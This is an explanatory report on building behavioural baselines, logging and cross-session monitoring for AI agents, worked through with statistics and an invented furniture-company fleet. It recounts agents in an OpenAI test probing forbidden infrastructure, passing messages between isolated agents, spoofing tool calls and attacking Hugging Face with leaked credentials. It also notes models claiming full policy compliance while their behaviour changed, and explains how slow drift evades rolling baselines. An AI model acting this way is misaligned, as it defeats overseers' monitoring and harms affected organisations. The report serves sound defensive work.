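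A behavioural baseline might have given the earliest warning. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model that led the attack, it found that the model had probed forbidden infrastructure more and more often as training went on. Comparing a model with its own past is a natural way to detect such slow drift. However, a baseline that counted all unauthorised communication equally would have missed the sharp rise in serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, because the overall rate stayed roughly level during that run.

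Agents had been exchanging notes through the store since May, so a baseline built in June might also have included this as normal behaviour. Gartner's analysts had warned of the same problem with users who are already misbehaving when profiling begins. Peer comparison has a similar weakness. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly joined it, so attackers were typical of that group, though they would have stood out among all the tens of thousands of agents in the test.

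The intrusion happened during a test, under conditions that differ from a customer deployment. The agents had hacking tasks, many of them impossible, and some had far larger reasoning budgets than OpenAI's products allow. Most ran on an unusually persistent research model that OpenAI never meant to release. OpenAI reports that adding the instructions and software it uses in production can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less frequent in the same test. A furniture company has little reason to expect its support agents to behave like this, but it may have a shared service through which they could pass messages, such as the notes field in a customer database.

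### Misuse that providers cite without counts

Anthropic and OpenAI also describe misuse in general terms to justify analysing requests together. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why the company began keeping more customer data in June 2026, and mentions repeated variations of a prompt, state-sponsored espionage and data extortion. When OpenAI previewed an alternative in August, it listed repeated probing of safeguards, coordination across accounts and threats disguised as routine research.

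In these statements, neither company says how many cases there were, what share single-request checks missed, or how many innocent customers the wider analysis flagged. Both companies also had a policy or product to defend. Their statements are therefore weaker evidence than the two incidents, for which investigators published dates, methods and at least some numbers.

Both companies also compare one request with many requests, rather than one session with many sessions. OpenAI's list includes an agent that continues after the user has told it to stop. The instruction and the disobedience would normally be in the same trace, so a per-session monitor could catch this. Part of the providers' argument therefore supports reading whole traces, which doesn't require remembering anything after the session ends.

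The most convincing example is Anthropic's description of attackers who send hundreds of variations of a prompt. Someone reading the trace can notice the repetition within one session, and counting refusals per account can reveal it across sessions. Comparing text across accounts is necessary only when the attacker also changes accounts.

Anthropic claims, without giving an example, that extortion campaigns become visible only when its classifiers examine many requests together. "Only" seems too strong, because a ransom demand is often recognisable by itself. But an attacker could write the demand elsewhere and use the agent just to sort stolen files, which might look like ordinary document processing unless the provider connected it with the earlier theft.

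OpenAI gives no example of *coordinated accounts* either. GTG-1002 is the nearest documented case. Anthropic does not say how many accounts the group used or what connected them. Shared targets, similar text or common payment details might connect such accounts, but an ordinary baseline for each account probably would not if every account is new.

Neither statement mentions *stolen customer credentials*, although they would be a natural reason to compare an account's activity with its past activity. In the Hugging Face intrusion, one agent found 14 leaked credentials belonging to Hugging Face users and confirmed that they allowed changes to the site. The logins were valid, so a departure from the owners' usual activity could have been an early sign of misuse, provided the owners had used their accounts enough to establish a pattern. Hugging Face does not say whether such a departure was among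 the signals it correlated. It did close the flaws that let an uploaded dataset run code, which protects the site regardless of who is logged in.

### The cases compared by signal

The table lists signals that could have exposed each kind of harm. Most entries are inferences from the published accounts. OpenAI tried its own monitors on some of the sessions, but nobody has published a test of all these signals on the original data.

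| Case | Rule or monitor within one session | Simple count | Link between sessions, accounts or agents | Departure from a baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Possible if one session contained a long sequence | Attack-tool use per account | Many unrelated targets | Possible for accounts with a history |
| Hugging Face intrusion, at OpenAI | Network rule; trace reader | New entries in the package store | Messages shared between isolated agents | More probing as training continued |
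| Hugging Face intrusion, at Hugging Face | Block on code in uploaded datasets | Not published | Several security signals together | Unusual activity on leaked logins |
| Repeated prompt variations | Strong if all are in one session | Similar prompts or refusals | Needed if the attacker changes accounts | Adds little |
| Extortion | A ransom demand | Weak | Theft followed by sorting of files | Unclear |
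| Coordinated accounts | Weak | Weak for each account | Shared targets, text or payment details | Weak for new accounts |
| Stolen customer credentials | Only blatant requests | Higher total use | Simultaneous use from two places | The owner's usual activity |

Neither documented incident clearly required a statistical baseline. Counting or linking activity could have exposed both, and at OpenAI a properly enforced network rule might have prevented the harm. But these incidents are on record partly because they were large and conspicuous. One was sustained enough to trigger an alarm, and the other overloaded a service and then compromised another company's servers. A thief who takes a few customer records a day and stays near the average may never trigger an investigation. Published cases therefore under-represent inconspicuous harm, where the theoretical case for a baseline is strongest.

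In both incidents, linking related activity was slow even after an alarm. Anthropic spent ten days identifying accounts and victims. OpenAI connected its agents with the Hugging Face intrusion only when the two companies compared credentials, a server name and an outside account that appeared in both investigations. METR relied heavily on tracing messages to the agents that had written and read them, and it estimates that its whole investigation used about $400,000 in computing credits.

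## Recording activity and linking sessions to an agent

OpenAI and Hugging Face could connect their investigations because their records shared some details. Likewise, a cross-session monitor can group two sessions only if their records have something in common. An organisation therefore has to decide what to record before it needs the records. In *Auditable Agents*, Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tried to work out who was responsible for an action without the usual logs, and could recover only part of the answer.

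### What a record must hold

A useful record describes one action, usually a tool call. It should identify who asked, which agent and model version acted, whose permissions the agent used, which tool it called on what data, what the result was, and when it happened. Here is an invented record from the furniture company, where an employee has asked the support agent for a customer's delivery address:

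| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 6 October 2026, 14:03:27 UTC |
| Session and step | Ticket 58213, step 3 |
| Requester | Employee E-114 |
| Agent | Support agent, copy 212 |
| Versions | Model 4.2, instructions 31 |
| Permissions | Service account "support-read" |
| Called by | No other agent |
| Tool and data | Customer look-up, customer C-7741 |
| Result | Success, returned address and last ten orders |

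The requester field lets the company count this employee's look-ups across 750 tickets, and the version fields let it compare the fleet before and after an update. The customer number is enough for counting look-ups, so the record doesn't need the address.

Nian and colleagues show that one missing field can make a rule impossible to check, however many events the log contains. For example, a rule might allow the support agent to email only the customer who opened the ticket. If the log records each email's recipient but not the ticket's owner, nobody can tell from the log whether an email followed the rule. Nian and colleagues also distinguish logs that only mention an action from logs that allow someone to reconstruct it. A log that records a database call but omits the query only mentions the action, so it cannot be used to count the customers an employee had looked up.

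The record should include failed attempts too. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent rewrites it, and a person approves the second version. A log of completed actions would show only one ordinary email. Repeated probing consists almost entirely of failures, so a company that records only successes can't detect it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed logging system, would also record who approved an action, what text the approver saw and when.

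Sources disagree about whether to record the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out because its form varies between models, it raises privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid logging it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls for developers to build systems that capture it, including the plans an agent rejected. The Hugging Face intrusion is a good reason to keep it, because some agents wrote that the attack was outside their task. But a baseline built from counts doesn't need it, so the choice depends on whether the company wants the records for detection or for investigation.

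The volume of data is manageable if the records are short. A support session with six tool calls (one to read the ticket, four look-ups and one email) produces six records, so 30,000 sessions a day produce 180,000. At a kilobyte each, that is 180 megabytes a day. Coding sessions produce more records. In SyFI TraceLab, a collection of usage statistics hosted by the University of Washington, the average coding session has about 92 tool calls, with a median of 23 and more than 1,200 in the longest 1% of sessions.

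Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can’t Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here’s What It Will Take*, argue that logging every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank. They point out that network engineers solved a similar problem by sampling, for example logging one packet in 1,000. Sampling would work poorly for divided tasks. If the furniture company kept one session in ten at random, about 5 of the 50 sessions in the earlier example would remain, and testing their sum would catch the task about 3% of the time instead of 97%. The company would do better to keep a short record of every action and keep the full text only for high-risk agents. This fits Srikumar and Nguyen's other proposal, to monitor more closely where the stakes are higher.

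### The AEBA draft

Srikumar and Nguyen also call for a shared format, because companies that record different fields can't easily combine their logs. Sharif's AEBA draft proposes one. Anyone may submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and it lapses after six months unless a newer version replaces it. Sharif posted the second version on 26 August 2026, and it expires on 27 February 2027. No part of the task force had adopted the first version, which its status page listed as an individual submission with no review stream or responsible director. Wu and colleagues (2026) submitted a rival draft in July on how to observe agents and stop or redirect them.

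An AEBA event has ten mandatory fields: the format version, an event ID, an agent ID, an ID for the "host runtime" (the software environment that runs the agent), the time, a sequence number, a fingerprint of the previous event, the event's type, its category, and a payload with the details. The eight categories include tool calls, payments, delegation to another agent, and deployment changes such as a new model version. In Sharif's sample event, the payload holds the name of a payment tool, the recipient, the amount, the duration of the call, and the outcome.

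None of the mandatory fields identifies the person who made the request, the permissions, the session or the model version. Software can infer the model version from the last deployment event, if the company logged one. The other three would have to go into the payload, where two companies might store them differently. Sharif's own baseline includes the computing cost per task, but the mandatory fields aren't enough to calculate it because they don't mark where a task begins or ends.

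Every event must carry a digital signature. The signer computes it from the event's text and a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the text has not changed since. The fingerprint links the events into a chain:

fingerprint stored in event i = SHA-256(event i − 1),

where SHA-256 is a standard function whose output changes completely if any character of its input changes. If somebody deletes event 14,822, event 14,823 still contains its fingerprint, so the deletion leaves a visible gap.

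Each agent has its own chain, which causes a problem for agents that last only minutes. If the furniture company gave copy 212 a new ID for every ticket, each chain would be about six events long, and an intruder could delete a whole session without leaving a gap. Keeping one ID for copy 212 across all its tickets avoids this.

A signed record can also be false. *AEBA*, Sharif's promotional post for the format, describes the agent's own process observing its behaviour and signing the result. This is risky because an agent that controls the process could sign a false record, and METR found agents spoofing tool calls during the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft also lets the host runtime sign, which is safer if the agent can't tamper with the runtime.

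*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a stricter design. The agent writes its own account, while three separate programs capture its tool messages, shell commands and file changes. After the session, software compares the two records and scores how well they agree. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), the US standards institute's cybersecurity centre has also called for logs that agents can't alter.

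This kind of protection seems to add little delay. Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds for checking each action before it runs and writing a tamper-evident record. They found such protection in only two of the approaches they surveyed.

The third part of the draft lets organisations exchange baselines. Sharif requires a short-term baseline, with a recommended window of 24 hours, and a long-term one of about 90 days. If the furniture company moved its support agents to another host, it could send both baselines so that the new host had a history of the agents' behaviour. The sender must sign the baseline, name the agent or peer group it describes, and state how long it remains valid. A recognised authority must also sign the list of agents in each peer group, so that an agent can't falsely claim to belong to a group with a looser baseline.

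The signature identifies the sender, but the receiver still has to judge whether the recorded behaviour was harmless and whether it suits the new job. The exchange is also unfinished. An appendix was supposed to specify exactly how to write a baseline, so that two parties would compute the same fingerprint from the same data, but the appendix is blank in the August version.

### Deciding which sessions belong together

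Complete and accurate records may still not show which sessions belong to the same agent. Short-lived agents are the clearest case. In Help Net Security's *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a software company's security chief described AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. The security team may see the network traffic but not know which agent produced it.

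*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving each agent a persistent ID, because an ID for the model or type of agent can't separate identical copies. An agent that runs for 30 seconds has no history of its own, so the company also needs an ID for the role and version that the copies share. With both IDs, it can trace a bad email to copy 212 and compare that copy with the whole support fleet.

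*Sub-agents* can also break the link between recorded activity and the agent that requested it. If the support agent asks a billing agent to check a refund, and the billing agent reads a bank account number, the database log contains only the billing agent's credential. Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data* (2026) covers a report by Arrakis Security, a vendor that examined thousands of its customers' agents. Some could pass a task to another agent running under its own credentials and receive the output, although nobody had granted them that agent's permissions.

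*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a standard fix from software engineering. Every record carries an ID for the whole workflow, an ID for the current task and the ID of the task that called it. Software can then start from the bank-account look-up and follow the calling IDs back to the support agent and the original ticket. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing agents, also records the whole chain of people and agents, and limits each sub-agent to permissions that every member of the chain has. If the employee who opened the ticket isn't allowed to read bank details, the billing agent isn't allowed to read them on his behalf.

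A *shared service account*, a login that belongs to software instead of a person, makes separate agents look like one user. If all 500 copies use "support-read", the database log shows one very busy user, as with OpenAI's package store. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, says agents in many companies run on shared credentials or inherited permissions and that ownership is often unclear. Giving each copy its own credential solves this. Adding the copy's ID to each record takes less work, but it works only if the agent can't write a false ID.

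Merging also happens when two users share one credential, such as two colleagues, an employee and a thief, or an employee and an agent. Help Net Security's *Most companies count AI agents as insiders* (2026) reports that the last case is now common, and describes agents that log in and act with a person's own permissions.

Suppose an employee's baseline is 30 customer look-ups a day by hand, with a standard deviation of 5. A thief who uses her password to look up another 25 raises her total by 5 standard deviations, which is easy to detect. Now suppose a support agent handling 60 tickets a day uses the same login. The agent's daily total has a standard deviation of 1.5 × √60 ≈ 11.6, so the standard deviation of the combined total is about 12.6. The same theft now raises the total by only 2 standard deviations, below the threshold of 3. Recording whether the person or the agent made each look-up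 would make the theft a change of 5 standard deviations in the employee's own total again. Sharif's draft also requires software that can detect simultaneous use of one key. Such software would help against a thief but would constantly flag this legitimate arrangement.

*One person with several accounts* presents the reverse problem, because the company has to join records that look separate. Sharif would flag a burst of new agent identities created by one keyholder, but an attacker can use a different key for each. The company then has to rely on indirect clues, such as a shared payment card or network address. These links are guesses, since a family may share a card and an office may share an address. Each link also reduces the person's privacy by revealing more about them.

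A session's record can't reliably identify who made the request if the agent's trigger doesn't properly secure requests. Arrakis found that 22.9% of agents had at least one such trigger, and in some cases anyone who knew the web address could start the agent. About 76% of enabled agents had not run in 60 days, and roughly a quarter of these dormant agents could be started from outside by an unsigned request. As many as 44% had not run in 180 days, so even Sharif's 90-day baseline would be empty for them. Some of these agents may have quarterly jobs, but an unexplained run after six months is suspicious enough to check without any statistics.

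### How wrong links weaken detection

The earlier calculation assumed that the company had correctly grouped all 50 sessions of a divided task. Suppose instead that only 25 of the 50 sessions in its group belong to the task. The other 25 are harmless sessions linked by mistake, and the rest of the task's sessions are outside the group. The expected sum falls from 40 to 25 × 0.8 = 20. The noise stays at √50 ≈ 7.07, because harmless sessions vary as much as the others, and the threshold stays at 26.3. An alarm now occurs only if the sum is at least (26.3 − 20) / 7.07 ≈ 0.89 standard deviations above its expected value, so detection falls from about 97% to about 19%.

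For a group of n sessions of which k belong to the task, the chance of detection is

1 − Φ(3.72 − 0.8k / √n),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a normally distributed value with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 is below x. Everything depends on k / √n. These are the results for several kinds of mistake:

| Sessions from the task | Unrelated sessions | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 97% |
| 25 | 0 | 61% |
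| 50 | 50 | 61% |
| 25 | 25 | 19% |
| 100 | 100 | 97% |

Missing half of the task's sessions does exactly as much damage as finding all of them and adding 50 unrelated ones. Making both mistakes is much worse. When half of every group is unrelated, the company needs a group four times as large as one with no unrelated sessions, containing twice as many sessions from the task, to get back to 97%. An attacker who takes only what he needs may never run that many sessions.

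This is a reason not to link sessions on weak evidence just to make the groups larger. If the company has 25 sessions that certainly belong together, adding 25 more improves detection only if more than about 10 of them are from the task, because k must grow faster than √n. With exactly 10, k / √n is 35 / √50 ≈ 4.95, slightly below the original 5. These figures still assume that sessions are independent, so real groups would probably do worse.

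### What the provider, the deployer and the cloud platform can see

Usually, no single company has all the fields in the sample record. The model provider receives prompts from many customers, so it is best placed to notice one attacker working against 30 organisations, but it sees only what passes through the model. Anthropic reports in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) that it has no reliable way to group separate API requests into sessions, so it analysed a sample of 998,481 tool calls one at a time. It couldn't tell whether financial trades that its model ordered had taken place, and it suspected that many apparent data thefts were tests.

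Anthropic can link sessions in Claude Code because that is its own product. The GTG-1002 group used Claude Code, and Anthropic would presumably have found the campaign harder to reconstruct if the group had built its own agent on the API. A provider's ability to monitor across sessions depends on which of its products the customer uses. Deployers could help providers link sessions by sending a session ID with every API request, although a malicious deployer could send false ones.

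The deployer sees the effects of the agent's actions. The furniture company knows which records the agent read, whether the email went out and which employee opened the ticket, but it can't see that the same person is trying the same trick on three other retailers.

The cloud platform that hosts the agents can record logins, network traffic and calls to its own services for many customers. Some platforms also read traces, as Google Cloud's detector does. The platform can't observe what an agent does in a system hosted elsewhere, and how much it may analyse depends on what the customer has switched on.

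| | Sees well | Usually can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Prompts and requested tool calls across many customers | Real effects, and which API requests form one session |
| Deployer | Effects, permissions and its own staff | The same activity at other organisations |
| Cloud platform | Logins, traffic and use of its own services | Effects on outside systems, and often the purpose of a task |

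The Singapore Consensus divides the work differently. Developers should build the logging system, deployers should adapt and protect it, and whoever runs the software that coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent. That works inside the furniture company, but when its agent sends a task to a delivery firm's agent, it is less clear who should keep the records consistent, because each firm coordinates its own agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* suggests that the first firm send a signed token stating what the second agent may do. An investigator could then confirm the handover if both firms had kept their logs and were willing to share them.

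### How many organisations keep baselines for agents

The best-known figures come from a survey that Abnormal AI published in November 2026. The company sells behavioural security software, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared. According to IT Brew, the survey covered 525 cybersecurity professionals at organisations with more than 1,000 employees.

About half of respondents said their organisations kept baselines for AI agents, compared with 76.2% for employees' sign-ins, Help Net Security reports. The figure was also about half for service accounts and connections between programs, so the gap is partly due to an older neglect of software identities. Asked how well they could establish normal behaviour for agents, 46% answered "not at all effective", according to Abnormal AI, while about two in five rated their organisations very or extremely effective. Oddly, few answered in between.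 The split may reflect real differences between simple and complicated fleets, or respondents may have understood "baseline" differently.

Other answers are hard to reconcile. About 87% of respondents said that behavioural baselining was mostly or fully in operation at their organisation, and about 72% thought they were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from software identities than from people. Yet 43.6% had difficulty defining normal behaviour for agents. Nobody checked whether the baselines existed or had ever detected anything, so "about half" is best read as the share who believe they have a baseline.

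Patricia Titus, a security executive at Abnormal AI, blames poor inventories, saying companies don't know which agents they have or who is responsible for them. She also thinks current tools are designed more for human behaviour than for agents. Other vendors' surveys support her first point. In Gravitee's *Enterprises Have Learned to Deploy AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 900 technology leaders in the US and UK, 97% ran agents that call other agents, but only 17% gave each agent its own identity. Only one in eight could fully reconstruct what an agent had done 30 days earlier.

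Salt Security, which sells API protection, asked people at more than 380 organisations a similar question. ITmedia's *AIエージェントを「追えない、止められない」 約半数が経験する“暴走”、浮上する3つの盲点* reports that 12.5% could trace all their agents from the first instruction to the final result, and over 60% needed hours or days of manual work to find out what a given agent had done the day before. Both companies sell products for this problem, but their results agree closely despite different respondents and questions. If the figures are even roughly right, many of the organisations that claim to have baselines for agents can't reliably attribute the activity those baselines depend on.

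## Building and updating the baseline

Once a company can attribute its records, it has to turn them into a description of normal behaviour. The furniture company collects about 180,000 records of tool calls a day, too many for anyone to compare one day with another by reading them. It needs features, which are quantities that software can calculate from the records, and an estimate of how much each feature usually varies.

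### Choosing the features

Amazon's cloud business recommends different features for each type of agent, because generic thresholds cause false alarms for some agents and miss harm by others. For a support agent, AWS's *AGENTSEC07-BP04 Behavioral anomaly detection and agent containment* suggests outgoing emails and retrievals across customers. A fuller set for the furniture company might look like this:

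| Feature | Measure for the support agent | Change worth checking |
|---|---|---|
| Mix of tools | Shares of ticket reads, look-ups and emails | Emails become most of the calls |
| Order of calls | Which call follows which | An email goes out before any look-up |
| Data touched | Tables read, and whose records | First read of the payroll table |
| Volume | Look-ups per session | 10 instead of 4 |
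| Timing | Seconds between calls, length of session | 40 look-ups in one second |
| Destinations | Email domains and outside services | A domain that no session has contacted before |
| Contacts with other agents | Tasks handed over, number of partners | Messages to an agent with an unrelated job |

The mix of tools is harder to measure for a coding agent, which may do most of its work through a single command line. Badertdinov and Golubev (2026), in *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, sorted the commands from 143,209 runs into types such as searching, reading, editing and testing. In a check of 500 actions, their sorting rules agreed with the consensus of six language models 82% of the time on the main type of action, but only 69% of the time on the kind of edit. If a new model writes its commands differently, sorting errors could look like a change in behaviour.

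Some features are much steadier than others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models the same 19 office tasks ten times each, with simulated tools. The similarity of two runs' tool order was

1 − (edit distance / length of the longer sequence),

where the edit distance is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence into the other. If one run has four calls and another differs in only one of them, the similarity is 0.75. The average was 0.87 for the order of tools and 0.69, on a related measure, for the arguments that the agents gave them. The final wording matched less than 5% of the time.

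Yagubyan concludes that varying arguments are harmless and that checking the first two calls is enough to flag most inconsistent runs. That may be reasonable for predicting task success, which the study measured, but it is poor advice for security. An email's recipient and the customer whose record the agent reads are both arguments. An attacker can also leave the harmful call until last.

*Detecting Intent Drift in AI Agents With Runtime Behavioral Data* (Ben Naim, 2026) gives an example in which hidden instructions make a support agent read a table of personal data instead of the ticket table, then send the results to an outside site. The agent still reads a database and sends a message, as it always does, and only the table and the destination have changed. The company can avoid most of the noise in tool-call arguments by recording categories instead of exact values. For example, the text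 of an email differs every time, but whether it goes to the customer who opened the ticket should almost never change.

Combining all the features into one score can hide a large change. *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposes an index that is a weighted average of 12 measures of stability, where 1 means perfectly stable. Drift is reported when the index stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows. Tool use has a weight of 0.25, so if an agent's tool use changed completely while every other measure stayed perfect, the index would fall only to 0.75 and no drift would be reported. Rath tested the index only in simulations.

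Judging every feature separately has the opposite problem, which is too many chance alarms. When Badertdinov and Golubev compared two halves of the same agent's runs, at least one of six measures appeared to differ 31% of the time, but three or more appeared to differ only 0.8% of the time. A company can cut chance alarms by requiring several features to change together, but it will miss an attacker who changes only one.

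### Measuring distance

The standardised distance z = (x − μ) / σ works for one feature at a time. It misses odd combinations. Suppose that support sessions with more look-ups usually last longer, with a correlation ρ of 0.8. For two features, the combined distance D is

D² = (z₁² − 2ρz₁z₂ + z₂²) / (1 − ρ²).

A session that is 2 standard deviations high on both features has D ≈ 2.1, which is unremarkable. A session that is 2 high on look-ups and 2 low on duration has D ≈ 6.3, although neither feature reaches a threshold of 3 by itself. Somebody may be using the agent to copy records quickly. Statisticians call the general version the Mahalanobis distance:

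D² = (x − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x lists the session's features, μ lists their averages, and S is the matrix of their variances and covariances.

A mix of tools is a set of shares that add up to 1, so it needs another measure. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two mixes, P and Q, with the mix halfway between them:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ / mᵢ), with mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ) / 2.

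Here pᵢ and qᵢ are the shares of tool i. Identical mixes score 0, and mixes with no tool in common score 1.

The company needs both z and divergence, because a session can look much more unusual on one than on the other. The usual support session has one ticket read, four look-ups and one email. If the agent instead reads the ticket, looks up one record and sends four emails, the divergence is about 0.23, even though the total number of calls is normal and look-ups are only 2 standard deviations low. The session with 10 look-ups has a z of 4 but a divergence of only 0.03, because look-ups dominate both mixes.

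No single divergence threshold suits every agent. *AgentMark* (2026) reports an average divergence of 0.18 between repeated runs in a tool-use test, and 0.46 in one with less constrained actions. The tests used different models, which may explain part of the gap. A company should measure how much its own agent varies on repeated tasks before deciding what counts as unusual. It should also calculate the divergence over many sessions, because six calls give a very rough estimate of an agent's mix of calls.

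Borrowing a threshold is even riskier. *Qualixar OS* (2026) suspends an AI judge, a model that scores other agents' work, when the divergence of its scores exceeds 0.877. If the divergence is calculated with natural logarithms, it can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69, as the bounds in *Beyond Entropy* (2026) imply, so the threshold would never be reached. With base 2 logarithms, the divergence exceeds 0.877 only when the two distributions barely overlap. Applied to tool use, this threshold would not flag the session with four emails.

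Events that have never happened before need a separate rule. If no support session has ever contacted an outside domain, the average and the standard deviation are both 0, and z is undefined. The detector in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) keeps 16 kinds of baseline for people, jobs and other entities. It flags some events simply because they are new, such as a job's first connection to an outside address, and uses z for volumes. Flagging new events suits a support agent, because nearly all the tables and destinations it uses will appear within a day or two. A coding agent that regularly installs new packages would trigger flags constantly.

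### The agent's own past, its peers or a fixed reference

All these distances depend on what the company compares the new activity with:

| Reference | Detects well | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's recent past | Sudden changes | Slow drift, and harm present from the start |
| Its peer group at the same time | One copy that behaves differently | Changes that affect every copy |
| A fixed reference from before deployment | Slow drift and fleet-wide changes | Harm already present in the reference |

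Peer comparison is useful when outside conditions change. If a product recall doubles the number of look-ups one morning, every copy will behave differently than it did before, but copy 212 will still resemble the other 499. A fixed reference, by contrast, flags harmless changes as well as harmful ones.

The peer group has to be narrow, because agents with the same role and model version can behave differently if their effort settings or the software around the model differ. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 31 actions per task at its low effort setting and 54 at a much higher one. Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with a dedicated editing tool in one software setup and 92% in another.

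Even within a good peer group, being different is weak evidence of harm. For example, copy 212 of an agent may be the only one writing in German because it receives all the German tickets. *ProvAgent* (2026), a system that investigates attacks on computers, compares a suspicious item with its most similar counterpart and with harmless items of the same type. It instructs its analyst model to raise an alarm only if the differing behaviour is itself suspicious.

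### A new agent with four sessions

A new agent has almost no past, and its peers may not match it exactly, so its baseline can be a weighted average of its own sessions and theirs. Suppose the furniture company also runs purchasing agents, one per country, each with its own instructions. They average 20 tool calls per session. The agents' averages have a variance of 25 around that figure, and each agent's sessions have a variance of 100 around its own average. The company adds an agent for Portugal, whose first four sessions average 32 calls.

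The weight on the new agent's own record is

w = 25 / (25 + 100/4) = 0.5,

so the estimate of its normal level is 0.5 × 32 + 0.5 × 20 = 26 calls. The weight rises with the number of sessions n as n / (n + 4), reaching 80% after 16 sessions and 90% after 36.

Next comes a session with 60 calls. The estimate of 26 is itself uncertain, with a variance of (1 − 0.5) × 25 = 12.5, and single sessions add their usual 100. The standard deviation is therefore √112.5 ≈ 10.6, and

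(60 − 26) / 10.6 ≈ 3.2.

The session's distance exceeds a threshold of 3. If the company had used only the four earlier sessions, the distance would have been 2.5 and the session would have passed. If it had used only the peer average, the distance would have been 3.6, but the company would also flag more ordinary sessions if the Portuguese agent's work requires more calls.

This method works best when the agents differ somewhat. The 501st copy of the support agent has the same model and instructions as the other 500, so the variance between copies should be close to 0, and the new copy's own record should get almost no weight. It can use the fleet's baseline starting with its first ticket.

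AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* advises collecting two to four weeks of data for a first baseline. For a fleet with 30,000 sessions a day, the reason to wait that long is to include weekends and other regular variation.

### How updating hides slow drift

Normal behaviour changes as products, customers and instructions change. AWS therefore recommends a rolling baseline, recalculated from recent data, and warns that a baseline frozen at deployment will eventually flag every day as anomalous. It suggests weekly windows for agents under active development and monthly or longer ones for stable agents.

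But a rolling baseline follows slow drift. Take the support agent whose refund rate rose from 10% to 16%, and suppose that it rose by 0.04 percentage points a day for 150 days. With 1,000 complaints a day, chance alone moves the daily rate by about 1 point. The average of the previous W days lags behind today's rate by 0.04 × (W + 1) / 2 points:

| Reference | Gap on day 150 | Approximate standard deviations |
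|---|---|---|
| Previous 7 days | 0.16 points | 0.2 |
| Previous 30 days | 0.62 points | 0.6 |
| Previous 90 days | 1.8 points | 1.8 |
| Frozen at the start | 6 points | 6 |

The first three gaps stay the same however long the drift continues, but the gap from the frozen reference keeps growing and passes 3 standard deviations after about 75 days. In this case, a fixed limit of 13% would have caught drift that a weekly baseline could not, although AWS claims that automatically adapting baselines catch drift that fixed thresholds miss.

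An attacker can exploit the lag. Suppose an employee who normally looks up 30 customers a day, with a standard deviation of 5, steals one record on the first day, two on the second, and so on. Her daily lookups stay only about 4 above her average for the previous week, or 0.8 standard deviations. After 100 days she has stolen 5,050 records. A frozen baseline would probably flag her around day 15, when she had stolen 120.

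*From Admission to Invariants* (Fernandez, 2026) compares an updating reference with a frozen one in a simulation where an agent gradually moved from mostly safe tools to mostly riskier ones without breaking a rule. One detector compared the agent with its own accumulating history. Its score peaked at 0.388, then fell to 0.270 within 38 steps as the new behaviour entered that history. A score based on a frozen reference rose to 0.217 by the end of the simulation.

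The experiment shows how the signal fades, but not that the frozen reference detects drift sooner. The two scores use different scales, and the frozen one took more than 200 steps to reach its threshold. In another scenario, where the agent delegated tasks through longer and longer chains, the frozen method did much better, partly because the other method did not measure delegation at all. Fernandez used simulated and scripted agents and left tests with live language models for later.

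It is sensible to keep both references, because the rolling one catches sudden changes and the frozen one catches slow ones. When the company deliberately relaxes its refund policy, somebody reviews the new behaviour and approves a new frozen reference. The company should also keep the old references, because a series of small approved changes can add up to a large one that nobody would have approved.

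### Changes that move the whole fleet

If a model update adds the same amount δ to every copy's look-ups, it also adds δ to the peer average. Each copy's distance from that average stays the same:

(x + δ) − (μ + δ) = x − μ.

Peer comparison therefore reports nothing, however large the change.

Such shifts are common. In Badertdinov and Golubev's data, the average number of actions per task fell from 24.4 with GPT-5.4 to 12.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Opus 4.7 calls tools less often and starts fewer sub-agents than its predecessor. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* lists a change in the default effort setting from high to medium. A company that had never specified the setting would get less effort from every copy after changing only the model's name.

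Asking agents whether they still follow the rules will not help detect changes in their behaviour. In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang and Hsu (2026) swapped the model behind an agent while keeping its memory and rules the same. Across 5,760 test runs with three models, some swaps changed the agent's decisions significantly and others did not, but every model reported full compliance with the policy.

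*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever the provider releases a new model version, discarding the old baseline and building a new one before the agent returns to work. This approach is safe, but expensive if it closes the support desk. The company could instead move 25 of its 500 copies to the new version and assign tickets to all copies at random. Those 25 copies handle 1,500 tickets a day. If they averaged 5 look-ups per ticket while the others averaged 4, the difference after one day would be about 25 times its standard error, assuming independent sessions. A product recall could not explain the difference, because it would affect both groups alike.

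Saved test requests offer another check. *RADE* (2026) defines the drift between versions t and t + 1 as

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)],

where g(x) is the type of outcome for request x, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a person. If 32 of 400 saved tickets end differently after an update, D is 8%. The company should also run the old version twice, because some outcomes will differ by chance. *RADE* itself cautions that the measure misses changes within one type of outcome. A refund of $40 and a refund of $400 would count as the same.

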